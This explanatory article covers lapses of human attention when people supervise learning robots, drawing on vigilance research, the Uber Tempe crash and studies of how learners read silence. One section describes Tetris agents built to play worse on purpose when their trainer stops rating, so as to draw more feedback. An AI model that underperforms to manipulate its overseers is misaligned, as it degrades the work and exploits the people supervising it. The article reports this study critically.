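# Human inattention in supervised robot learning

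## What does it mean to supervise a robot that is learning?

Supervised robot learning is an arrangement in which a robot improves at a task by practising it while a person watches, rates what it does and stops it when something is about to go wrong. That person is the supervisor. A lapse is any period in which the supervisor is not following what the robot does, whether through distraction, tiredness or absence. Practice usually goes on through a lapse: the robot keeps acting, and keeps changing its behaviour on the strength of whatever happens next. (In machine learning the phrase "supervised learning" means something else, fitting a program to examples with known right answers. A robot's supervisor supervises in the everyday sense.)

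An early paper on lapses in supervision, *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), gives the example of a household robot learning to put away dishes. The robot already has a decent way of handling cups but is still experimenting with more efficient ones. If it experiments while nobody is there to stop it, it would probably leave broken glass all over the floor. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) adds an owner to the example. The owner rates the robot while it puts away four cups in a row, then turns to the sink and misses its first attempt at a plate, so the robot gets no feedback on the task it had never tried before.

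### How the robot learns

Both kitchen examples use reinforcement learning, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces to the commonsense idea that an action followed by a good result should become more likely. A state is the situation the robot faces, such as where the cup stands. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as pushing the cup left, and a state-action pair is one action taken in one state. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the robot receives a number called the reward. When a program computes that number from the task itself (cup in place, cup on the floor), it is called an environmental reward, and the robot receives it whether or not anyone is watching.

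A reward indicates how good the robot's action was, but not which action would have been better. The robot has to find that out by trying different actions, which is called exploration. Exploration trades off against exploitation, which means using what the robot already knows works.

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to turn rewards into a policy. The robot keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state-action pair: its estimate of the total reward to come if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects one entry:

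Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the robot ends up in, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 in a simplified version of the dish task, in which a robot pushes a cup across a table of 48 squares to a goal at the edge. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −125 if the cup falls, and −1 for any other push. If the robot's estimate for pushing the cup east from some square is 10, and the best estimate on the next square is 40, the new estimate after the push is 10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 40 − 10) = 12.5. The value of the goal spreads back to earlier squares in this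 way, one push at a time.

The robot learns from falls in the same way. If an entry stands at 0 and the push sends the cup over the edge, the entry drops to −12.5 (treating the fall as the end of the attempt). That is enough to discourage the robot from repeating that push from that square, but the next square has its own entry, which doesn't change. On a six-by-eight grid, 28 pushes send a cup over an edge. A supervisor starts to look useful here because a robot learning from environmental reward alone could, in the worst case, try all of them.

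The robot would also deliberately try actions it rates as poor. In the 2018 experiments, it chose actions at random, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power Q/τ, where Q is the action's estimated value. With the constant τ at its starting value of 0.5, the robot was about 7.4 times as likely to pick an action whose estimate was one point higher, but it still sometimes picked the worse one. Q-learning needs this because, as Barto explains, the proof that the estimates converge on the true values requires the robot to keep revisiting every state-action pair, including those it currently rates as poor.

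### What the supervisor supplies

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback by intent into evaluating, instructing and describing, with a further category for unintended signals such as a grimace. The three inputs that matter most when a person supervises a robot at work are evaluative feedback, demonstrations or corrections, and interventions. The robot loses something different in each case when the person's attention lapses.

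Evaluative feedback is a rating of "good" or "bad" for an action the robot has just taken. In the 2018 study, participants used two buttons to rate only the direction of the latest push. Such ratings can convey information missing from the task's own score (the environmental reward), such as the owner's dislike of plates stacked on bowls even when none has broken. They also speed up learning. The researchers put the goal at the table's edge because a robot without human feedback learns to avoid edges, and therefore the goal. When the ratings stop, this robot can keep learning from the score, but more slowly and towards whatever the score measures. A robot with no score, like the household robot Metz and colleagues use as an example, has nothing left to learn from.

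In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task, while a correction is shorter and responds to something the robot just did. A person can record demonstrations in advance, in one attentive session, so later lapses in attention don't affect them. But demonstrations are rarely enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) explain why in *MILE*, using the example of a robot loading a dishwasher. Small inaccuracies carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it performs worse and eventually breaks the dishes. Corrections fix this because a person gives them in the situations the robot actually reaches, so someone has to be watching when it reaches them. *RoboCopilot* (2025) combines the two in a now common order, using demonstrations to train a first policy and then having a person watch it run and take over when it fails.

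The timing of a correction may also hold information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) starts from the idea that if corrections reflect a person's running judgement of the robot, their timing is a clue to the goal the person has in mind. A distracted supervisor would make that clue less reliable, even when the correction itself was right.

In an intervention, the supervisor blocks the robot's action or takes over control. Much current work on physical robots builds on HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a robot practise and corrects it by remote control. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that HIL-SERL needs the operator when the arm oscillates around one spot, when wrong value estimates keep driving it away from the object, or when an obstacle is in the way.

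When interventions stop, the robot loses both protection and data. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), both come from the same control loop. Every 0.2 seconds, the system computes the robot's proposed action, checks whether the person has taken over, executes the person's action if so and the robot's if not, and stores the result. Each record has a slot for the human action, which is empty both when the owner is at the sink and when the owner is watching and content.

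An intervention that a supervisor misses may not have shown the robot a better action. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports on eight people, all familiar with remote control of robots, who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The sample is small and no real damage was at stake, but the result suggests that in many cases a missed intervention harms the robot more by failing to stop it than by failing to show it a better action.

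Practice has nonetheless moved towards inputs that depend on a person watching the robot. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from complete demonstrations to targeted intervention, which concentrates human effort on the states where policies most often fail. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that a lapse in the remaining minutes of attention does more harm.

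### Kinds of lapse

"Not paying attention" covers several situations that do different damage:

- A missed moment. The owner is at the sink when the first plate goes up. The lapse may last seconds, and its cost depends almost entirely on what the robot happened to do in them.
- A late reaction. The owner sees the plate tilt and grabs the controls after it has slipped. On a robot that acts every 0.2 seconds, a person who needs one second to respond is five actions behind, so a late "bad" can also land on the wrong action.
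- Careless feedback. The owner presses "good" without having looked. The robot does receive a signal in this case, and the signal is unreliable. Both kitchen papers allow for mistakes by supposing that the teacher is right 90% of the time.
- A long absence. The owner goes to work and comes back in the evening. The 2018 study imitated this by sending participants behind a curtain to fill in a survey while the robot made five attempts without them.
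- Permanent departure. The owner loses interest, and the ratings already given are all the robot will ever get. After each participant in the 2018 study went home, the researchers continued the robot's learning in simulation from attempt 21 to attempt 150, so most of its practice took place after its teacher had left for good.

A supervisor who isn't intervening may still be paying attention. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well learning converged, and that letting the robot explore alone within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance. Under its procedure, operators keep their hands off after a severe deviation until the attempt times out, and give a full demonstration only after five failed attempts in a row. An operator following those rules does nothing for long stretches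 while paying close attention, and the robot's records look the same as they would if the operator were inattentive.

This is why it helps to separate being present, being attentive and being able to act in time. In 2018, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues defined attention as watching the robot and staying aware of its actions. They avoided having to measure it by fixing the attentive periods beforehand and telling the robot when they were. In the 2019 study the robot had to detect attention itself, but it actually detected presence. Participants wore a red jacket, and before each action the robot used an overhead camera to check for red in a rectangle in front of the table. Somebody daydreaming there would have counted as attentive, while somebody at the other workstation, who was free to glance over and could hear the cups land, would have counted as inattentive.

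Attention also does not guarantee timely action. Participants in these two studies could rate an action once it was over but had no button to prevent it, and one of the 2019 participants asked for a way to do so. The experiments followed from the broken-glass example, in which a person stops the robot, but they had people grade the robot instead, so they give little evidence on whether supervisors can step in fast enough. Stepping in on time is harder with faster robots. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that a supervisor usually has to guess the robot's next action and decide whether to take over before seeing it. An owner who is watching closely but expects the robot to slow down near a glass jar will still be too late if it does not.

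### The assumption of continuous supervision

For a long time, researchers designed learning methods as if none of this happened. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes how work on programs that choose their own questions used to treat the source of answers as an oracle, consistent and unbiased, until ratings from real people forced researchers to accept bias and inconsistency. That changed their assumptions about the quality of the answers, but they still gave little attention to whether anyone was there to answer.

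In their 2018 paper, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues wrote that methods combining environmental reward with human feedback typically assume continuous supervision, which is "unlikely to hold" over long periods. In 2019, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explained that teachers have other tasks to do and other robots to oversee, or want a break. They added that existing methods interpreted a lack of feedback in the same way whether the teacher was absent or was watching and had chosen not to give any. They proposed attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), in which the robot explores when someone is watching and prefers approved actions when nobody is.

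Both papers assume these statements, and neither study set out to measure how often people at home look away. The closest thing to a measurement comes from one condition of the 2019 experiment, in which twelve participants divided their time between teaching the robot and copying out words by hand, and chose when to watch. On average they gave feedback on 5.83 of the robot's 12 actions. The experimenters had told them to balance the two tasks, so the figure is not a good guide to natural habits. It does show that supervision soon stops being continuous when the supervisor has something else to do, since each round lasted only about fifteen minutes.

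The assumption has persisted despite the criticism. HIL-SERL still needs a person throughout training, and Liu and colleagues object to it in 2026 on much the same grounds, citing fatigue, inconsistent response times and the cost of an operator's hours. Some designers now try to relieve the person of watching. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) replaces human gating, in which the person decides when to step in and so must keep watching, with robot gating, in which the robot decides when to call for help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and trains a second program to choose when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. Even there, human takeover remains the external safety backstop, which works only if somebody is watching.

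## Why do supervisors stop watching?

Supervisors sometimes choose to look away, as when the owner in the kitchen turns to the sink, but attention also lapses in people who are trying to pay attention. Psychologists studied both kinds of lapse long before anyone trained a robot by rating it, mostly in radar operators, pilots and industrial plant operators. Their findings are especially worrying for robot supervision, because a robot that learns well gives its supervisor less and less to notice.

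### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a simplified version of the job, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in one movement out of a hundred. Sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

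The accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. They also took longer to report the skips they caught. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The participants had nothing else to do and knew exactly what they were looking for, so neither a competing task nor confusion about the job explains the decline.

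Researchers still disagree about why performance declines during a long watch. Some think sustained watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. Consistent with this, people who have just finished a long vigilance task often describe it as demanding and stressful. Others blame boredom, arguing that so little happens that the mind drifts. The remedies Mackworth tested don't settle the matter. Shorter spells and breaks helped, as they should if attention runs down and recovers, but so did a telephone call in the middle of a watch, which gave no rest. Telling people how well they were doing also improved their performance, as did amphetamines for a while. Part of the decline may come from a change in expectations rather than a loss of attention. Someone who has seen hundreds of ordinary movements comes to expect another one, and may want stronger evidence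 before reporting a skip.

The disagreement affects how robot operators should be scheduled. Operators need shorter shifts if their attention runs out, but if they are bored, giving them more to do might work better than giving them a break.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to spot the machine's rare failures, a job people do badly. Drawing on Mackworth's work, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing is happening on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails.

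Early in training, a robot drops things, gets stuck and needs help every few minutes, so its supervisor has much more to respond to than someone watching Mackworth's clock. As the robot improves, it makes fewer errors, and supervising it becomes more like watching the clock's pointer. The vigilance decrement should therefore do the most harm late in training, when people have also started to trust the robot.

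### Trusting a system that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it has worked so far. A complacent supervisor looks at something else, whereas in the vigilance decrement people miss signals even while watching, as Mackworth's participants did with the clock.

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tied complacency to competition for attention. In a typical experiment, people controlled a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. People whose only job was to watch the engines had little trouble detecting failures. Someone with two jobs shifts attention to the one that seems to need it, and each stretch without a failure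 makes that choice seem sensible.

This also helps explain why training is only a partial remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. People who practice with a reliable system mostly see it work. Experiencing failures firsthand helps trainees more than being warned about them, but months of normal service may then weaken the effect of a few staged failures.

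If complacency carries over to learning robots, people should miss more errors by a competent robot than by a poor one. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction. Each of 60 people recruited from a university community supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from these corrections and that successful attempts would earn them more money. In fact, the robot followed fixed paths, and everyone received the maximum payment.

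For half the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts, and for the other half in 25%. The researchers also varied how easily an observer could tell from the arm's path where it was going. The arm took either a short, efficient route, a route exaggerated to reveal the destination early (legible motion), or a route that first headed towards the wrong holes. Each of the six conditions had ten participants.

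The published result is the opposite of what complacency would predict. People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's errors but only 2.8% of the good robot's. They also unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the good robot's sound attempts, against 2.0% of the poor robot's. When the robots took efficient or legible paths, people stepped in about a second earlier on the good one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Making the robot's destination easier to infer did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether it needed correcting.

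These figures are inconsistent, however. Wang and colleagues also report the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures: 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those, they left about 5.4 failures uncorrected, alongside about 15.7 successes, which makes the share about 26% rather than 4.1%. The same calculation for the good robot gives about 1% rather than 7.1%. Swapping the labels "good" and "poor" throughout gives 3.7% and 8.6%, which roughly match the published 4.1% and 7.1%. If the labels were swapped in the analysis, people missed more errors by the competent robot, as the researchers had originally predicted. Until someone checks the data, the study can't count as evidence for or against complacency.

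Another of its findings, which does not depend on those labels, is that participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the reverse of a vigilance decrement. They were still getting used to the robot in the first half. Even the good robot failed about one time in four, so they had plenty to respond to, unlike someone supervising a robot that fails once a week.

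### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An experimental driving system that Uber had fitted to the Volvo SUV was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. Like a robot's supervisor, the operator had the job of watching a system still under development and taking over when it got something wrong, although the car was not learning from her ratings.

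The operator of an automated test vehicle that hit a pedestrian had been watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Complacency fits this case better than the vigilance decrement, because 19 minutes is well under the half hour for which Bainbridge says people can sustain attention, and the decrement affects people who are still watching the road.

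The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's account of the findings. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and each time it lost its prediction of her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. An attentive person might have intervened in the 4.4 seconds in between.

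The car came from Volvo with automatic emergency braking and a function that monitored the driver's alertness, but both were inactive whenever the computer was driving. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported from the investigation that Uber's own braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber told investigators that the system relied on an attentive operator to intervene if it failed. Yet less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, the company had cut the number of operators in each test car to one, while General Motors' self-driving unit Cruise used two.

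The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate means of countering their complacency. Fortune reported that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

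Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That would have protected her whatever the operator was doing. A more conscientious operator would probably have helped too. But a company that runs many cars for many hours with one person in each relies on every one of those people to keep watching a road that the car usually handles without help. Bainbridge had explained 35 years before the crash why some of them would stop watching.

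### Feedback that dries up

People who teach a learning program have more to do than test drivers because they also rate what they see. The record of their ratings shows when they stopped rating.

One of the longest such records comes from Cobot, a chat program that Isbell and colleagues built for a text-only online world. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. Cobot learned which conversation topics, introductions and roll calls people liked. Over five months it took 63,123 actions of this kind, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one did so 594 times.

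Feedback fell over the months. Cobot's designers suggested that the novelty had worn off and that people whose preferences Cobot had already learned saw no reason to keep rewarding it. Their evidence for the second explanation was that two of the most dedicated trainers rated Cobot less and less often even though its behaviour had shifted towards what they wanted. Like robot operators who hold back on purpose, these people may have been paying attention the whole time.

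A TAMER agent learns to predict the rating a person would give each possible action, then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Li and colleagues report that in several studies, people gave these agents a lot of feedback early in training and very little later on. They suggest that people may get tired of pressing buttons.

Feedback does not always decline. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They too expected feedback to fall as people got used to the task, but it rose over the first three quarters of training, with some participants reaching one reward per action or more. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They were also paid between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked the cake alone at the end. Cobot's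 users had no clear finish and no money at stake, whereas a short game with both is about as favourable to sustained feedback as conditions get.

The same participants did give up on one kind of feedback. They could click on an object, such as the bowl, to attach a reward to it, but the learning program treated these rewards like any other. Many people tried the feature early on and later dropped it, saying, correctly, that it did not seem to work. On a real robot, however, feedback can work without appearing to. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines 20 studies of people teaching robots and finds that teachers judge whether a robot is learning mainly from what it visibly does. A robot may update its policy after every action and still look unchanged for a long time. If Sophie's trainers are any guide, some people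 will stop rating it during that time.

That last step is a guess. Dallas and colleagues list trust, workload, preferences, interaction quality and performance as the outcomes they collected from those studies, but not how attention changed over a session.

### Can the robot keep its trainer engaged?

If people stop giving feedback because things are going well, a robot could get them to resume by making mistakes. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tried this with 79 students training TAMER agents to play Tetris. In an earlier experiment, the amount of feedback had not differed significantly between people who thought they were teaching an agent and people who thought they were criticising a recording of one, so the researchers changed the agent's behaviour instead.

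The agent kept a running measure of how often its trainer had responded recently, with the latest moves counting far more than older ones. If the trainer had rated every move, the measure was 1. One missed rating cut it to 0.2, and a second cut it to 0.04. The lower it fell, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it expected the trainer to dislike. For comparison, some participants trained an agent that always played its best move. Others trained an agent whose bad moves followed a different trainer's lapses, so its misbehaviour was unconnected with their own lapses.

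Across all participants, agents that misbehaved did not receive significantly more feedback. They also cleared significantly fewer lines than agents that had always played their best when the researchers tested what each had learned. Knox and colleagues then looked only at successful trainers, reasoning that a deliberate mistake stands out only if the agent normally plays well. Among these 36 people, the agents that reacted to their own trainer's lapses received somewhat more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p < 0.1). The extra feedback didn't improve the agents' play. The researchers suspect either that ratings of bad moves do little to help an agent choose between good ones, or that annoyed trainers rate less carefully.

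The popular summary, that people give more feedback when the agent errs, rests on a marginal result in a selected group. Making the agent act worse as feedback declines also looks dangerous outside Tetris, because a robot carrying plates, for example, would perform worst when its supervisor had left the room.

A gentler approach is to show the trainer information. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) put Tetris-playing TAMER agents online and let people train them as often as they liked for a week. Of 70 people recruited, 51 provided usable data. Some saw a bar graph of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, others saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither.

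| What trainers saw | People | Time spent training | Feedback given | Lines per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 16 | baseline | baseline | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 2.2 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both graphs kept people training, and those who saw the uncertainty graph went on giving feedback long after the others had mostly stopped. Yet their agents had the lowest average score, possibly because of how the agents calculated uncertainty. Each agent compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which it had already received feedback, and the greater the distance, the taller the bar. Any rating in an unfamiliar position, even a careless or mistaken one, would therefore shrink the bar. Li and colleagues quote the management maxim that "you get what you measure", and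 think that trainers worked on shrinking the bar instead of improving the agent's play.

This is plausible, but the differences in the final scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). The experiment is good evidence that a display can keep people involved for longer, but only weak evidence that the robot learns more as a result, which is the purpose of the display. Competition may improve learning more. In earlier work that Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues summarise, agents that showed trainers how they ranked against others received more feedback and performed better.

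The 2020 study aimed to make feedback easier to give by having the agent read it from the trainer's face. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 pressed keys to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The agent learned only from the keys, because reading faces accurately in real time was too hard in that setting. Afterwards the researchers built a model that predicted each key press from the accompanying expression, and found in simulation that an agent could learn from the predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who knew that their expressions were supposed to count, since they tended to exaggerate them. The method therefore takes more effort than it seems to, and the trainer still has to watch the agent.

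## What should a robot conclude from silence or careless feedback?

A robot's records don't show why a rating is missing, so the designer of the learning method has to decide how the robot should interpret silence. The designer also has to decide how the robot should handle careless ratings, because they are recorded in the same form as careful ones.

### Ignoring silence

Policy shaping leaves silence out of the calculation. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced the method in 2013 as an alternative to turning "good" and "bad" into points such as +1 and −1 and adding them to the reward. With points, a designer has to decide how much a "good" is worth next to, say, a broken plate. In policy shaping, the robot treats a rating as evidence about which action is right, and the designer supplies only C, the probability that a rating is correct. If d is the number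 of "good" ratings for an action in some state minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. Each "good" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "bad" divides them by it. With C at 0.9, the value in both kitchen studies, one "good" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. A "bad" after a single "good" returns it to 0.5. If nobody has rated the action, d is 0, both powers equal 1, and the probability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for any C.

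To choose an action, the robot multiplies this probability by the one it gets from its own experience of reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, based on experience alone, it would push the cup east 40% of the time and in each other direction 20% of the time. With no ratings, it multiplies every figure by 0.5, and rescaling restores the original percentages. After one "bad" for east, it multiplies the east figure by 0.1 and the others still by 0.5, so the chance of pushing east falls to about 12%.

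Under this method, a lapse deprives the robot of information but does not mislead it. Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher rated every action correctly, the gain over learning without ratings was 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 1 is the largest gain possible. When the teacher rated only half the actions and got a fifth of those ratings wrong, the ratings still helped, but the gains fell to 0.13 and 0.22.

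The protection covers silence only, and Griffith and colleagues leave late ratings to future work. Nor does 0.5 mean that an action is safe. A push that nobody has ever rated scores the same as one with a "good" and a "bad", and higher than one with a single "bad", so a robot on its own may well prefer the untried push. (AMPS adds a rule about what to try when nobody is watching.)

A robot may learn better by assuming that silence means approval. In the 2015 paper *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this with 26 volunteers, who rated five-minute videos of Pac-Man. The character paused after each move to give them time, yet they stayed silent 30% of the time on average. Treating those silences as "good" improved the agent's learning, even when the researchers had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

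The result is weaker evidence about silence than it seems, because the researchers made the videos by playing the game themselves, and their moves were better than random. The agent learned significantly better from invented ratings that marked every move in the videos "good" than from ratings that marked every move "bad". An agent that treats silence as approval of competent play is therefore partly learning to copy that play. A robot in its first hour of practice mostly makes poor moves, and treating silence as approval would push it towards repeating them.

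### Reading silence as a message

Dog trainers often reward correct behaviour with treats and rarely punish mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argued that learning programs should also draw inferences from silence, and that the right inference depends on the trainer's habits.

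In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then decides whether to respond. After an action she judges right, she stays silent with probability μ+. After one she judges wrong, she stays silent with probability μ−. This gives

P(silence | the action was right) = (1 − ε) μ+ + ε μ−

P(silence | the action was wrong) = ε μ+ + (1 − ε) μ−

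If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is equally likely after a right action and a wrong one, and the robot learns nothing from it, as in policy shaping. If the trainer mostly punishes, μ+ is larger and silence suggests that the action was right. If she mostly rewards, silence suggests that it was wrong.

To find out what people do, the researchers asked volunteers to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added larger studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table shows the volunteer studies' results beside the totals for three of the paid studies, in which the agent appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

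| Strategy | How the trainer uses silence | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Seldom silent | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Mostly silent after wrong actions | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Mostly silent after right actions | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Mostly silent after both | 3 | 10 |

The 2014 paper labels the volunteer figures as participants, and the 2015 paper as training sessions. They must be sessions, because they add up to 227 and only 169 people took part. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers through dog-training groups, which probably explains why reward-focused training was the most common approach among volunteers but not among the paid workers.

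Neither column is a good guide to how often supervisors stop paying attention. The researchers counted a session only if the trainer pressed a button to say that training was complete, and 72 of the 169 people in the volunteer studies never finished one. In the paid studies, the researchers also dropped sessions in which the agent had learned less than half the task, to exclude people who were doing the minimum. Both rules are reasonable for a study of training strategies, but they remove many of the people whose silence came from inattention.

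When trainers stayed with the task, interpreting their silence improved learning. The researchers compared a learner that ignored silence with one that inferred each trainer's habits during training. The second learner looked at situations where explicit ratings had already shown which action was right, and checked how often the trainer had stayed silent after right and wrong actions. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the learner that ignored silence. Most of these trainers favoured rewards, so they left many wrong actions unrated, which gave the second learner more silence to interpret.

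A wrong guess about the trainer's habits can be worse than no guess. Loftin and colleagues simulated a punishment-focused trainer in a grid world, where the learner had to work out the intended destination and which obstacles to avoid. A learner that knew the trainer's habits found the right behaviour after about 51 steps and 11 ratings. One that inferred them needed 76 steps, and one that ignored silence needed 191. A learner that assumed the trainer was reward-focused failed in most runs, because it treated every silence after a right action as evidence that the action was wrong.

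Some people also change how they give feedback partway through a session. One volunteer described rewarding the dog at first and ignoring its mistakes, then punishing mistakes once it had "learned" the task. Early in that session, silence after a wrong turn meant the volunteer was letting the mistake go. Later, such silence became rare. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions used the same strategy in both halves, but these sessions were short, and a household robot would have to track its owner's habits over months.

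### When the silence may be a lapse

Loftin and colleagues' model has no separate term for a trainer who isn't watching. Adding one shows how quickly silence stops being evidence. The calculation below extends the model and is not a result from either paper.

A supervisor who mostly punishes might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 90% of the actions she judges right and 10% of those she judges wrong, as in the grid-world simulation. If she is always watching, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a right action and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore evidence that the action was right, because it is about six times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one.

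If she watches only half the time and is always silent when she isn't watching, the probability of silence becomes 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 = 0.93 after a correct push and 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 = 0.57 after a wrong one. Silence then favours "correct" by only about 1.6 to 1. For a robot that starts with a one-in-four chance of choosing the right push, silence raises the probability that the push was right to 67% if the supervisor is always watching, but only to 35% if she watches half the time.

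A learner that infers the trainer's habits could account for random lapses without help. It would interpret them as the habit of a quieter trainer and adjust its estimated rates of silence. Problems arise when the robot repeats the same action and adds up the silences.

| What the robot assumes | Odds on "correct" after one silence | After ten silences |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor always watches | 6 to 1 | 76 million to 1 |
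| She watches half the time, and each lapse is independent of the last | 1.6 to 1 | 130 to 1 |
| She watches half the time, and one lapse can cover all ten actions | 1.6 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The middle row raises the odds for a single silence to the tenth power, which is valid only if the supervisor's attention on each push is independent of her attention on the one before. That is unrealistic, because if she is at the sink for one push, she is probably still there for the next. The bottom row assumes she is either watching throughout or away throughout. The probability of ten silences is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.86^10 = 0.61 if the action is right and almost exactly 0.5 if it is wrong, which gives odds of about 1.2 to 1.

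Ten silences in a row can be weaker evidence about an action than a single silence. Even this quiet supervisor responds to about one right action in seven when she is watching, so ten straight silences would be unusual if she were there. If the action is right, there is only an 18% chance that she was watching, so the long silence is mostly evidence that she has gone. This would change if she rated even one other action in the middle of the run, because a single lapse in attention could not then have covered all ten pushes.

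The odds of 76 million to 1 are far too high even for a supervisor who never looks away, because they were calculated as if she judged the action afresh each time. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a teacher who misjudges an action in a particular situation may be more likely to misjudge it there again. If she judges the action only once, with a 5% chance of being wrong, and never changes her mind, ten silences favour "correct" by about 19 to 1.

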